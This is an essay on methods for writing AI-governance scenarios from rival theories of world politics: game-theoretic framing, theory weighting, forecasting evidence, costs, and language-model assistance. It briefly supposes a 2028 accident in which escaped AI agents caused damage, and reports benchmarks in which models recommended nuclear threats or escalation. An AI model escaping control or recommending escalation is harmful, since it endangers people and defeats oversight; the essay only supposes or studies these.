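
The climate's response to carbon dioxide does not depend on what anyone thinks, so the Dutch modellers could treat world view and reality as independent. But in international politics, each government is a large part of the other's situation. When leaders who believe realism build up their power, their rival responds in kind, and realism soon fits their situation. A constructivist would therefore object that the rows and columns of the table are not independent. Even de Vries and colleagues wrote that a convincing shared image of a sustainable and fair future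 would make that future more likely.

The objection is right, and the assurance game shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each government starts with a 60% expectation that the other will show restraint. Both then show restraint, because 60% is above the threshold of one half. If each government moves its estimate halfway towards what it has just seen after each round, the estimate rises to 80% and then 90%. If they start at 40%, both race, and the estimate falls to 20% and then 10%. The payoffs are identical in the two cases, so the difference in trust after two rounds comes from the governments' starting expectations.

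Janssen's decision-makers could discover their mistakes because the temperature didn't depend on their expectations. A government that wrongly sees an assurance game and shows restraint will also discover its mistake quickly, when its rival races ahead. Wrongly seeing a prisoner's dilemma does more damage and is harder to discover, because the government will race, watch its rival race in response, and conclude that it was right.

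The table can still be useful if its rows describe the situation on a particular date, such as the day after the 2028 accident. An author can then follow the scenario in each cell year by year, moving it to another row when the governments' actions change the situation. Some parts of the situation will change less than others. Leaders' beliefs can quickly alter how much each side trusts the other, but not how much damage the escaped agents did.

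A government that suspects it is in a needless race could also test that belief. For example, it could shut down one large computing cluster for a month, after announcing the plan and inviting its rival to do the same. If the rival refuses, the government loses only a month's work on one cluster. If the rival agrees, both gain evidence that they could not have obtained by racing.

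## How can competing theories be given probabilities?

Leaders who don't know whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game can give each game a probability and work out whether restraint is worthwhile. A scenario author who doesn't know which theory of world politics to believe can do much the same. The author gives each theory a weight, meaning the probability that it is the right guide to the case, and then estimates how likely an outcome would be if that theory were right. The overall probability of the outcome is

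P(outcome) = Σ *w*ᵢ × P(outcome if theory *i* is right),

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of theory *i* and the weights add up to 1.

In the test case, suppose an author wants to estimate the probability of a treaty with an inspecting agency by 2032. The numbers below illustrate the arithmetic and are not findings.

| Theory | Weight | Chance of a treaty if the theory is right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
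| Realism | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Liberalism | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.120 |
| Constructivism | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.185** |

The author's probability for the treaty is therefore 18.5%. About two thirds of that comes from liberalism, even though the author thinks realism is more likely to be right. Whatever the weights, the result must lie between 5% and 40%, the lowest and highest figures in the third column. Two people who agree on that column can therefore differ by at most 35 percentage points, however strongly they disagree about theory.

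### Changing the weights

Bayes' rule works for three theories as well as for two. One indicator could be that both governments pay for joint research into checking training runs by the end of 2029. If this happens, the author multiplies its estimated probability under each theory by that theory's old weight, then divides the results by their total so that the new weights add up to 1.

| Theory | Old weight | Chance of joint research | Product | New weight if it happens | New weight if it doesn't |
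|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Liberalism | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Constructivism | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.26** | **1.00** | **1.00** |

If the research happens, the new weights raise the chance of a treaty from 0.185 to about 0.29. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.15.

Both results assume that the forecast under each theory stays fixed, which is right only if the research affects the treaty's chances solely by showing which theory to believe. But the research would also make inspection easier, so even a committed realist should think a treaty more likely. If the treaty's chances under the three theories rise to 0.15, 0.60 and 0.35, the overall probability becomes 0.46 instead of 0.29.

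These revised chances must be consistent with the earlier ones. Under realism, the treaty had a 5% chance and the research a 10% chance. Even if every treaty came after such research, the chance of a treaty given the research could be at most 0.05/0.10 = 50%.

### When theories overlap

Weights that add up to 1 imply that exactly one theory is right, but several can be right at once. Causes acting together can make an outcome more or less likely than any of the theories predicts alone, which no weighted average of their forecasts can show. In the example, the average can never exceed 40%, the highest single forecast. The US–Soviet arms agreement of 1972 arguably needed both a realist cause, fear of the other side's missiles, and a liberal one, satellites that let each side count them. If an AI treaty also needs both kinds of cause, its chance when both are present could be well above 40%.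 An author could treat "both" as a separate case with its own weight, but three theories that can each apply or not give 2³ = 8 cases, and each requires another guess.

How an author divides up the theories also affects the result. With equal weights for the three paradigms, the treaty has a chance of (0.05 + 0.40 + 0.20)/3 ≈ 22%. If the author splits realism into two variants with the same forecast and gives all four theories equal weight, the chance drops to 17.5%, only because realism now counts twice. It is safer to weight the broad paradigms first and then divide each paradigm's weight among its variants.

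The forecasts under each theory are just as doubtful as the weights. Realist pessimists and realist optimists disagree about whether the two powers can make a deal. If the author consulted an optimist and raised the realist figure from 0.05 to 0.25, the overall chance would rise from 18.5% to 28.5%, almost exactly as much as the joint research raised it. An author should therefore give a range alongside the total and say which input changes the total most.

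Some intelligence professionals object to such numbers altogether. *Value of Precision* quotes a leading textbook by Mark Lowenthal, who warns that numerical probabilities can suggest precision that does not exist, and asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". The difference matters to a government only if it would act differently at 70% than at 60%.

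### Choosing a policy without weights

A government could also skip the weights and look for a policy that does tolerably well under every theory. Three analysts at RAND, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, developed this approach for long-term policy. According to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006), they consider the question "What will the future bring?" unanswerable and combine narrative scenarios with quantitative decision methods. RAND calls the method Robust Decision Making. Analysts use a computer to test a policy in a large number of futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then amend the policy. *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) applies the idea to national security.

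A small version needs only a table. Suppose Washington scores three policies from 0 to 10 under each theory, again with invented numbers. A policy's regret under a theory is the gap between its score and the best score any of the policies gets under that theory.

| Policy | Realism | Liberalism | Constructivism | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up US developers | 8 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Restrain US developers | 1 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
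| Keep pace and fund research into checking training runs | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The third policy is never the best but always close to it, so a government that wants to keep its largest regret small would choose it.

The same table shows how much the weights matter. If liberalism and constructivism stay in the 3 to 2 ratio used in the earlier example, the third policy has the highest average score whenever the weight on realism is between about 31% and 70%. Officials therefore don't need to agree on whether realism deserves 45% or 60%, because both weights lead to the same policy. At 80%, the best policy would be to speed up.

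Minimising the largest regret gives an eccentric theory as much influence as a well-supported one. Suppose we add a fourth theory, in which research into checking mostly helps spies steal the leader's methods. Under it, the three policies score 9, 3 and 1, in the order of the table. Their largest regrets become 8, 7 and 8, so the rule now recommends restraint, even though speeding up scores best under the new theory. Somebody therefore has to decide which theories are credible enough to include, which is a rough judgement of probability.

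### Foxes and hedgehogs

The main evidence that people should draw on several theories comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), an almost 20-year study of forecasts. As the economist Jason Collins explains in his summary of the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock typically asked experts to rate three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a governing party would lose strength, keep it or gain it. He then scored them on calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated expert's 10% predictions come true about 10% of the time, while an expert who discriminates well gives high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't.

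The experts barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-in-three chance, although they did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Neither years of experience nor forecasting within their own speciality made a difference. Their style of thinking did matter, and Tetlock described it using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things, distrust grand ideas and piece together information that sometimes conflicts. Foxes scored better than hedgehogs on both measures.

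One reason concerns the weighted sum. A forecaster who is not fully confident in a theory should also consider what would happen if it were wrong. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that few experts did this without prompting, and that they almost always calculated the odds as if their own view of the world were correct. In the treaty example, a realist who was only half convinced of realism but made this mistake would report 5% instead of 18.5%.

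Foxes also changed their minds more when events surprised them. They moved their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, while hedgehogs moved theirs by 19%, and in some exercises in the wrong direction. In the example, the joint research should cut the weight on realism from 0.50 to 0.19. A typical fox would cut it to about 0.32, and a typical hedgehog only to 0.44.

This supports combining theories, but only indirectly. Tetlock did not randomly assign people to think like foxes, so other traits may explain some of the foxes' success. For example, they were also more likely to remember their past mistakes. Hedgehogs asked to assign weights to several theories might still give 95% to their preferred theory.

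### Does imagining more futures help?

Tetlock also tested whether scenario exercises would make experts less overconfident. The economist Bryan Caplan's *Mind Wide Open* summarises the results. Tetlock had experts imagine a range of scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities for all possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, every outcome seemed more likely, and the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

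Tetlock's explanation is that detail makes a possibility easier to picture. A story in which Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario and Alberta considers joining the United States is more vivid than "Canada breaks up", and people following it overlook the alternatives. If Canada had broken up, the higher probabilities for secession might have looked like foresight, but probabilities that should add up to 100% can't correctly total 158%, whatever happens.

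Caplan adds that the exercise misled foxes who specialised in the subject more than anyone else. Hedgehogs dismissed the odd scenarios, which kept their probabilities from growing too large. The people best suited to writing scenarios from rival theories are therefore probably the most likely to believe too many of them. If an author writes eight careful chains for the test case and gives each a reasonable-sounding 20%, the total is 160%. Dividing every figure by 1.6 brings the total back to 100%, and a similar correction helped the British analysts who tested the scoring of hypotheses. But it shrinks every probability by the same proportion, even though those of the most vivid outcomes were probably inflated the most.

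Scenarios did better in a later experiment. Between 2011 and 2013, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a forecasting tournament for five university-based groups. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock co-led, used the tournament to test training. In the first year, the project randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. Each course took about 45 minutes.

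Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to use reference classes, starting from how often similar events have happened, and to average estimates from sources such as polls, models and expert panels. It also taught them to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias.

Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecasts and what happened. On their scale, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The table shows average scores for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

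| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, middle two weeks | In a team, first week | In a team, middle two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Over the whole year, both kinds of training improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The researchers dropped scenario training in the second year. In the table, it helped in a question's first week but no longer did by the middle weeks. That could be chance, but thinking of more possibilities may help most before much news has come in. Working in a team mattered at least as much as training. By the middle weeks, untrained team members were more accurate than people with probability training who worked alone.

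Scenarios may have helped here, when they had hurt before, because the training also warned people against predicting too much change and against giving probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Collins notes in *Better forecasting* that the training covered assumptions and drivers too, so it was fairly close to the methods that scenario authors use. The two studies also differ in their subjects and questions, so this explanation is a guess. Still, it suggests an easy precaution, which is to have everyone who writes a set of scenarios also write a set of probabilities that adds up to 100%.

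The benefits of training seem to last. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that a training module of less than an hour consistently improved accuracy by 6 to 11% in four years of forecasting tournaments. But the questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days, while a scenario for 2032 looks about six years ahead.

### Forecasts over 25 years

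Tetlock and colleagues, who proposed the scorecards for adversarial collaboration, had some rare evidence about forecasts over longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whose borders would change. By 2022 he could score all the answers. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 1, so they can't be compared with those from the tournament.

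| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of specialists | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Average score of other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Others' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

Specialists on nuclear proliferation did clearly better than other forecasters and also beat a formula that was given the rate at which such changes would occur. Specialists on borders had no such advantage over other forecasters. Accuracy declined over time about 2.5 times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

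Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and just nine of them counted as specialists on borders. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and admit that their design favoured finding some skill. AI governance moves faster, and no AI inspection agency has a record from which to take a base rate. Expecting specialists to do as well on the test case as they did on nuclear weapons would be optimistic.

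Tetlock and colleagues found that averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy at every time horizon, most of all at 25 years, and that the simple average beat most individual forecasters. They averaged the forecasts of people, not theories, but the result gives some support for using equal weights when an author doesn't know how to set them. Equal weights put the probability of the treaty at 22% instead of 18.5%, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

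The study also found that forecasters' priors about world politics correlated with their forecasts. In 1997 Tetlock asked the 34 forecasters whether the realist maxim that the strong do what they will was becoming irrelevant. Those who expected power politics to continue saw less risk of nuclear war over the following century, which he and his colleagues had not predicted. The correlations were moderate, between −0.37 and −0.47. People who thought nuclear deterrence was robust also saw less risk, and they earned better scores.

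Those scores don't justify giving realism or deterrence theory much more weight. No nuclear war happened, so anyone who gave it a low probability scored well. Proliferation specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. By Bayes' rule, 25 years without a nuclear war multiplies the odds in favour of the specialists' view by only 0.89/0.82 ≈ 1.09. If a war had occurred, the specialists would have scored worse than the others.

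The choice of score matters for outcomes like these. Suppose one author gives a 1% chance to limits imposed by force and another gives 10%, and then one government attacks the other's computing clusters. On a 0-to-1 scale, their Brier scores are 0.98 and 0.81, which makes them look about equally bad. A logarithmic score, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is 4.6 for the first author and 2.3 for the second. Tetlock and colleagues recommend it for catastrophes because it heavily penalises ruling out something that happens. Better scoring cannot supply missing evidence, however, and *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* finds expert judgement, statistical forecasting, prediction markets and scenario planning all problematic for rare events with large effects.

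Most forecasters who started with a risk of 10% or more over five years also raised it too little for longer periods. Authors can easily check for this mistake. If an event has the same independent chance *f* each year, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ, so a 1% annual risk grows to 63% over a century. An author who sees a 3% chance of an attack on clusters in each of the four years after the 2028 accident should give it 1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11% over the four years, but many would probably put it closer to 5%.

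### Joining forecasts to scenarios

Intelligence agencies have mostly kept structured techniques and probabilistic forecasting separate. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue for joining them in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, which RAND published in May 2026. They want US analysts to use forecasting within techniques they already know, such as scenario planning and red teams (groups that argue from an adversary's point of view). They present forecasting as a supporting discipline that would add explicit probabilities and carefully designed questions to these techniques without replacing them. Explicit probabilities could also replace the vague ratings in a matrix of hypotheses.

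A related method from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus sets out the steps. Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* has five.

1. Agree on the topic, the period and who will use the results.
2. Write scenarios in the usual way, break each one into drivers and then into observable signals, and turn the signals into questions with definite answers.
3. Arrange the questions on a map that shows which driver each belongs to.
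4. Feed the forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios as they change, and rethink a scenario when an answer contradicts one of its assumptions.
5. Brief policymakers, then repeat.

Because forecasters' time is limited, the second step keeps only questions whose answers would be informative. In the treaty example, the question about joint research is kept because its answer changes the chance of a treaty to either 29% or 15%.

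Good Judgment's summary *A Better Crystal Ball* quotes a similar hope from Tetlock and the historian Peter Scoblic, that policymakers could have a range of futures and regular updates on which is likely to emerge. The studies above tested parts of this combination, but none tested whether the whole leads to better decisions.

Anyone who wants to compare theories would also have to change the questions. Suppose a crowd of forecasters gives the joint research a 26% chance, as the author's weights imply (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.26). A crowd whose members all expected 26% under every theory would report the same number, but the outcome would not help them choose between theories. To tell the two crowds apart, the organisers would have to ask for the chance of the research under each theory. Ten questions would become thirty, and the forecasters would first have to agree on what it means for realism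 to be right.

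## Which futures does each method add, and what does it cost?

Every way of varying the theory takes extra resources. For example, asking forecasters the same questions under three theories triples their work. The table shows how each method changed the test case and what the method required. An asterisk marks an outcome that an earlier method already produced. Like all results for the test case, these are illustrations, not findings.

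| Method | Outcomes beyond the starting six | Starting outcomes missing | Expertise and information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six paradigm variants | Limits imposed by force, cartel of states and firms, two rival blocs | National control of laboratories | Someone who knows each theory well, including those they reject; public facts |
| Six Allison accounts | Ceiling on paper, personal deal, patchwork of product rules, lopsided control | Open race, US-led bloc, treaty, rules set by firms | Specialists on both governments; agencies' powers and budgets, officials' views |
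| 15 mechanism pairs | Race with a shared taboo, national control that each side inspects, patchwork* | US-led bloc | Command of several theories; little new information |
| 40 sketches, ten kept | Buyers' club, limits imposed by force*, two rival blocs*, inspected national control* | None | A facilitator and people from varied fields |
| Two rival teams | None; their list already included force* and two rival blocs* | None together; three for the hawks alone, one for the treaty advocates alone | Sincere holders of two views, a neutral chair, equal access to evidence |
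| Nine belief–situation cells | Joint pledge that nobody checks, two rival blocs* | US-led bloc, national control of laboratories | Evidence about what leaders believe |

Adding securitisation to the mechanisms also produced an outcome in which courts in the damaged countries set limits. Together, the methods increased the number of outcomes from six to 18. The key assumptions check and the scoring of hypotheses added none.

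Which method gets credit for an outcome depends partly on the order in which the methods are used. The sketches seem to add only a buyers' club, but a team that began with them would have found four outcomes beyond the starting list.

Allison's models lost the most starting outcomes because they described only what happened inside two governments, which left out blocs and wider treaties. They also added the most outcomes, so they complement the paradigms well. The Allison accounts and the paradigm variants together cover 13 of the 18 outcomes, and replacing the variants with the 40 sketches raises that only to 14. Another author would get different totals but would probably find similar gaps.

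### From units to hours

Units range from a sketch that can be two sentences long to an account of the Chinese government that could take weeks. As a starting assumption, each unit takes one person three hours. Each rival team counts as eight units because it writes a causal chain for each of eight outcomes.

The last column of the next table replaces that assumption with unequal guesses: half an hour for a mechanism pair or a sketch, 12 hours for an Allison account, six hours for a team's chain, including its replies to the other side, and three hours for everything else.

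| Method | Units | Hours if all units take equal time | Hours with unequal times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigm variants | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Allison accounts | 6 | 18 | 72 |
| Mechanism pairs | 15 | 45 | 7.5 |
| Sketches | 40 | 120 | 20 |
| Rival teams | 16 | 48 | 96 |
| Belief–situation cells | 9 | 27 | 27 |

If every item takes the same time to produce, the sketches take the most time in total of any method, and the Allison accounts tie for the least. Under the unequal time estimates, the Allison accounts take more than three times as long in total as the sketches. The accounts take longer in total whenever one account takes more than 40/6 ≈ 6.7 times as long as one sketch.

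Records of real exercises provide a rough check on the time required. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research built five scenarios for the world in 2045. Grand-Clément's *International Security in 2045* estimates that each expert gave around 28 hours over about seven months. That makes about 420 hours for the 15 core experts, excluding the project team's preparation and analysis, which took even more time.

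Those experts judged pairs quickly. They started with 73 factors, such as trust in institutions, and rated how strongly each one influenced every other, for a total of 5,256 ratings (73 × 72). Later they rated whether 76 possible developments could occur together, which required another 2,739 ratings. An expert who completed every rating and did nothing else for 28 hours would have had about 13 seconds for each. Half an hour per mechanism pair may therefore be more than is needed, although it includes time to write down a reason.

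Working quickly left less time for discussion. On more than 2,200 pairs of factors, the experts' ratings ranged from no influence to strong influence. They discussed 14 of these pairs in a workshop, and the project team dealt with the rest. Some of the disagreement may have been about theory, since a realist and a liberal would probably differ over how much attitudes to multilateralism affect other factors. The project averaged the ratings, which hides that kind of difference.

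Other exercises used fewer hours. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a one-day workshop that the Canadian think tank CIGI and the government's Privy Council Office ran in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 people discussed five AI scenarios, which comes to about 210 hours if each worked seven hours. That total excludes the time spent writing the background paper they received in advance. The two-day Berlin workshop of 2018, with 21 experts, comes to 294 hours if each worked seven hours a day.

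All three totals are higher than any figure in the table, mainly because many people did the same work. If 15 people each worked through every unit, all the figures would be 15 times higher and the ranking would stay the same.

Scenario methods also take calendar time, which is separate from hours of work. *Outsmarting uncertainty*, a summary from the Australian university QUT, says scenario planning often takes 12 to 18 months. RE-ENGAGE, a European research project on outside powers in Eastern Europe and the Western Balkans, scheduled its scenarios for its second year so that they could build on earlier studies of the regions. The UN experts' 28 hours amount to less than a working week, but their process took too long for a government that needed an answer within a month.

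### Costs that hours leave out

Readers have to absorb every scenario a method produces. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) reports that workshops usually end with three to five narratives. For each pair of outcomes, a reader may also want to know what would show that one was becoming more likely than the other. Six outcomes form 15 pairs, and 18 form 153. A good indicator distinguishes between the outcomes in many pairs at once, but somebody still has to check which pairs.

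A table with one row per theory also gives weak theories as much space as strong ones. Readers may infer that each of six variants has a one-in-six chance, even if nobody estimated probabilities. Dropping the theories the author considers weak would reintroduce the author's prior, so it is better to keep them and print a weight beside each theory, with the main evidence against it.

Using rival theories makes it harder to give officials the single message they often want. Cass-Beggs and da Mota could tell governments to start preparing now, partly because they had chosen their five scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks. When scenarios come from rival theories, restraint may prevent a disaster in one future and cause a defeat in another. An author can still recommend a policy with low regret, such as "keep pace and fund research into checking training runs", but this is less stirring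 than a call to race or to stop.

Saving hours can also remove the benefits of participation. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues, who designed a scenario workshop for the Swedish municipality of Borås, consider participation key to changing people's mental models and giving them a sense of ownership. An official who spends a day defending a theory they dislike may learn more than one who reads a summary of all 18 outcomes.

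### Measuring the quality of scenarios

No published study seems to have compared these methods on the same AI drivers. The closest research is on simpler techniques. In slides for a talk, Dhami and Önkal described a planned study of brainstorming, the cone of plausibility and Simple Scenarios. Separate publications on each technique followed, including *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* (Dhami, Wicke and Önkal, 2022).

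In the Simple Scenarios technique, analysts use a list of drivers to write a best case, a worst case and a baseline. In *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique*, Önkal and Dhami compared these three types using scenarios about migration. They judged quality by completeness, relevance, plausibility, coherence and transparency, and looked at whether it was related to the order in which people wrote the scenarios, the number of drivers and the indicators people chose.

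*Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of brainstorming, defined high, medium and low levels for the same five criteria.

| Criterion | A high rating requires | A low rating means |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Drivers, outcomes, some assumptions and background | Drivers or outcomes, but not both |
| Relevance | Three or more contexts, such as political, economic and security | One context or none |
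| Plausibility | Clear links between specific drivers, outcomes and assumptions | No links between drivers and outcomes |
| Coherence | No contradictions | More than one contradiction |
| Transparency | Further effects of every outcome | No further effects |

Wicke and colleagues asked 40 students in Turkey what might happen within six months if the government banned Syrian refugees from entering. Each student wrote three to six scenarios, and over half were rated highly. Students who wrote more scenarios did not write worse ones. Turkey made that decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could check the forecasts in each student's first scenario. On average, 45% were accurate. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether brainstorming helped.

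These criteria can reward padding. The insurers in the eclectic scenario did not affect its ending, but if a rater counted its contexts as political, economic and security, cutting the insurers would remove the economic context and lower the scenario's relevance from high to medium. A scenario also counts as plausible here if it explains its links clearly, even if the explanation is wrong.

A bigger problem for comparing theories is that the criteria apply to one scenario at a time. Six realists could write six scenarios that each meet the criteria but all start from the same assumptions. Abdelwahed and colleagues add two requirements from the scenario literature: each scenario should challenge what the organisation expects, and the set should contain structurally different stories. *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025) offers another set of criteria from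 the same field.

A fair test would randomly assign groups to methods and give each group the same four drivers and the same number of hours. Raters would score each scenario without knowing which method the group had used, then count the distinct outcomes and mechanisms in each set. Researchers can run such tests, since *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025) reports a controlled experiment on a modified scenario method.

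### Do language models make the methods cheap?

A language model can draft 40 sketches in minutes. In a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts, 63% reported using AI for scenario development, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI*.

*Human-Machine Collaboration for Strategy Foresight* describes a pilot in which an Australian state government used language models. According to QUT, staff hours fell by 60–70%, costs fell by about 60%, and the team produced eight scenarios instead of the usual four. The same saving would reduce the UN project's 420 expert hours to 126–168. The UN project might not save as much, however, because the models saved staff much of the work of extracting information from documents, while the UN experts spent their time on judgements and arguments.

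Checking the scenarios soon becomes the most time-consuming part. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) describes 8,356 generated scenarios about the risks of AI agents at work. Forty-five recruited workers rated 450 of the scenarios, about 5%. At ten minutes each, reading the full set would take almost 1,400 hours.

The researchers also had a language model rate every scenario. On a five-point scale, the workers gave an average of 4.03 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality, while the model gave 4.81 and 1.80. The researchers took these ratings as a sign that the scenarios were well grounded, but the originality scores are less encouraging for someone who wants futures that nobody has considered. Automatic rating also has limits. In *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa* (2025), models agreed closely with a human evaluator about faithfulness but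 struggled with more subjective judgements.

Polyscene automates the search with a logic program instead of a language model. An analyst writes down the actors, their objectives and the events that could occur. The program searches every permitted chain of events up to a set length and keeps one for each distinct outcome. Abdelwahed and colleagues gave it six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021 and allowed five events. Across its eight scenarios, five of the 15 pairs of countries go to war. Three of those five pairs actually went to war within five years, and none of the other ten did.

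Five pairs picked at random from the 15 would have included all three wars only about 2% of the time (10/455). But Abdelwahed and colleagues published the model in 2026, when they knew which wars had happened, so hindsight may have influenced how they built it.

Polyscene also rejects any story in which an actor's move neither serves that actor's objectives nor responds to another actor's move. This assumption about behaviour is close to Allison's single rational chooser. An analyst could vary the theory by keeping the same starting facts and giving the actors realist, liberal and then constructivist objectives, and each rerun would take few resources. However, Polyscene can only combine events that someone has modelled. When drought restricted the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo by rail, and Polyscene missed this because its model contained no railway.

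### What models recommend by default

A model asked for a scenario without a theory will still make assumptions about how states behave, and tests of foreign-policy decisions give some idea of them. In the largest of these tests, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) turned 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country in charge and adding framing sentences. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

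In crises, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Actual use stayed below 2% for every model. The share also varied by country, averaging 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias.

Arms control is closer to the test case. GLM chose the option not to cooperate in 72% of its answers and Google's Gemini did so in 69%, while ERNIE chose to cooperate in 59%. These figures don't show that the first two models are realist and the third liberal, because the two options left out cooperation with conditions, the position that most liberals and some realists would take. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the arms-control questions, 14 of 24 answers selected it, and all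 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

Other tests show different leanings. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) found that models often gave less escalatory advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain, whereas in the nuclear benchmark the United States got the most restrained advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models tested in war games were prone to sudden escalation. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models chose the most escalatory option only once in more than 700 decisions, although they took more risks when the question described losses instead of gains.

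These studies used different models, options and situations, and developers replace models quickly. A scenario author who wants to correct for a model's prior would therefore have to test that model on the questions that matter to the scenario, rather than look up the prior in one of these studies.

### One model in several roles

Assigning theories to a model seems an obvious remedy, but there is apparently no published test of whether a model told to argue as a realist, a liberal and a constructivist produces three independent analyses. In related work, *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) proposes simulated panels for scenarios about subjects such as the move to net-zero emissions, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models as players in games to revisit theories of conflict and cooperation.

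Using one model for every role may produce less disagreement than using human theorists, who draw on different training and experience for the judgements that a paradigm leaves open. The model makes all those judgements from the same training, so it may change the vocabulary from role to role but keep the same view of China. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) warns that models can reproduce distortions in their training data and in prevailing narratives.

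A formula shows how much this could matter. If *n* forecasters make equally large errors and any two of them have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. With invented correlations, 15 people at *ρ* = 0.2 are worth about 3.9 independent forecasters. One model playing 15 roles at *ρ* = 0.9 is worth about 1.1.

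Running the model again can produce different answers, but this does not solve the problem because the differences do not come from a theory. In the nuclear benchmark, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Neither the facts nor the instructions had changed between runs.

Using several different models may help on some questions. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) examined how models judged the risk of a wider war after two missiles flew towards British bases on Cyprus. The models reasoned fairly consistently about NATO's rules but disagreed about Britain, depending on whether they gave more weight to its military position or to its politicians' statements. That resembles a real disagreement between theories. But models can also share a prior assumption. Jensen and colleagues found significant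 differences on crisis escalation in 27 of the 28 pairs of their models, but in none on whether a state should build nuclear weapons, where nearly every answer was no.

Models have an advantage over a partisan team because they were trained on the theories its members reject. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that, in simulated nuclear crises, models raised credibility and reputation unprompted and reasoned in ways that students of international relations would recognise. A model could therefore draft the constructivist chain for a group of realists, and a constructivist could correct it. An author could check whether the roles differ in substance by removing the theoretical vocabulary from each chain and asking a specialist to match it to its theory.

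### A day, a month or a year

The six paradigm variants are the best choice for a single day. Four people have about 28 hours between them, which is enough to write the variants and spend the rest of the day objecting to individual links. The variants require only public facts. A group with no expert in one of the theories could have a model draft that theory's chain, but should leave time to check it.

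Two people can work about 300 hours in a month. They could add the Allison accounts, which together with the variants take about 90 hours on the unequal estimates, and spend much of the remaining time interviewing specialists on Chinese ministries. If they can't find such specialists, the 40 sketches are a better use of the month, especially with participants from countries outside the main rivalry. The nine belief–situation cells are worth adding when there is good evidence about what leaders think.

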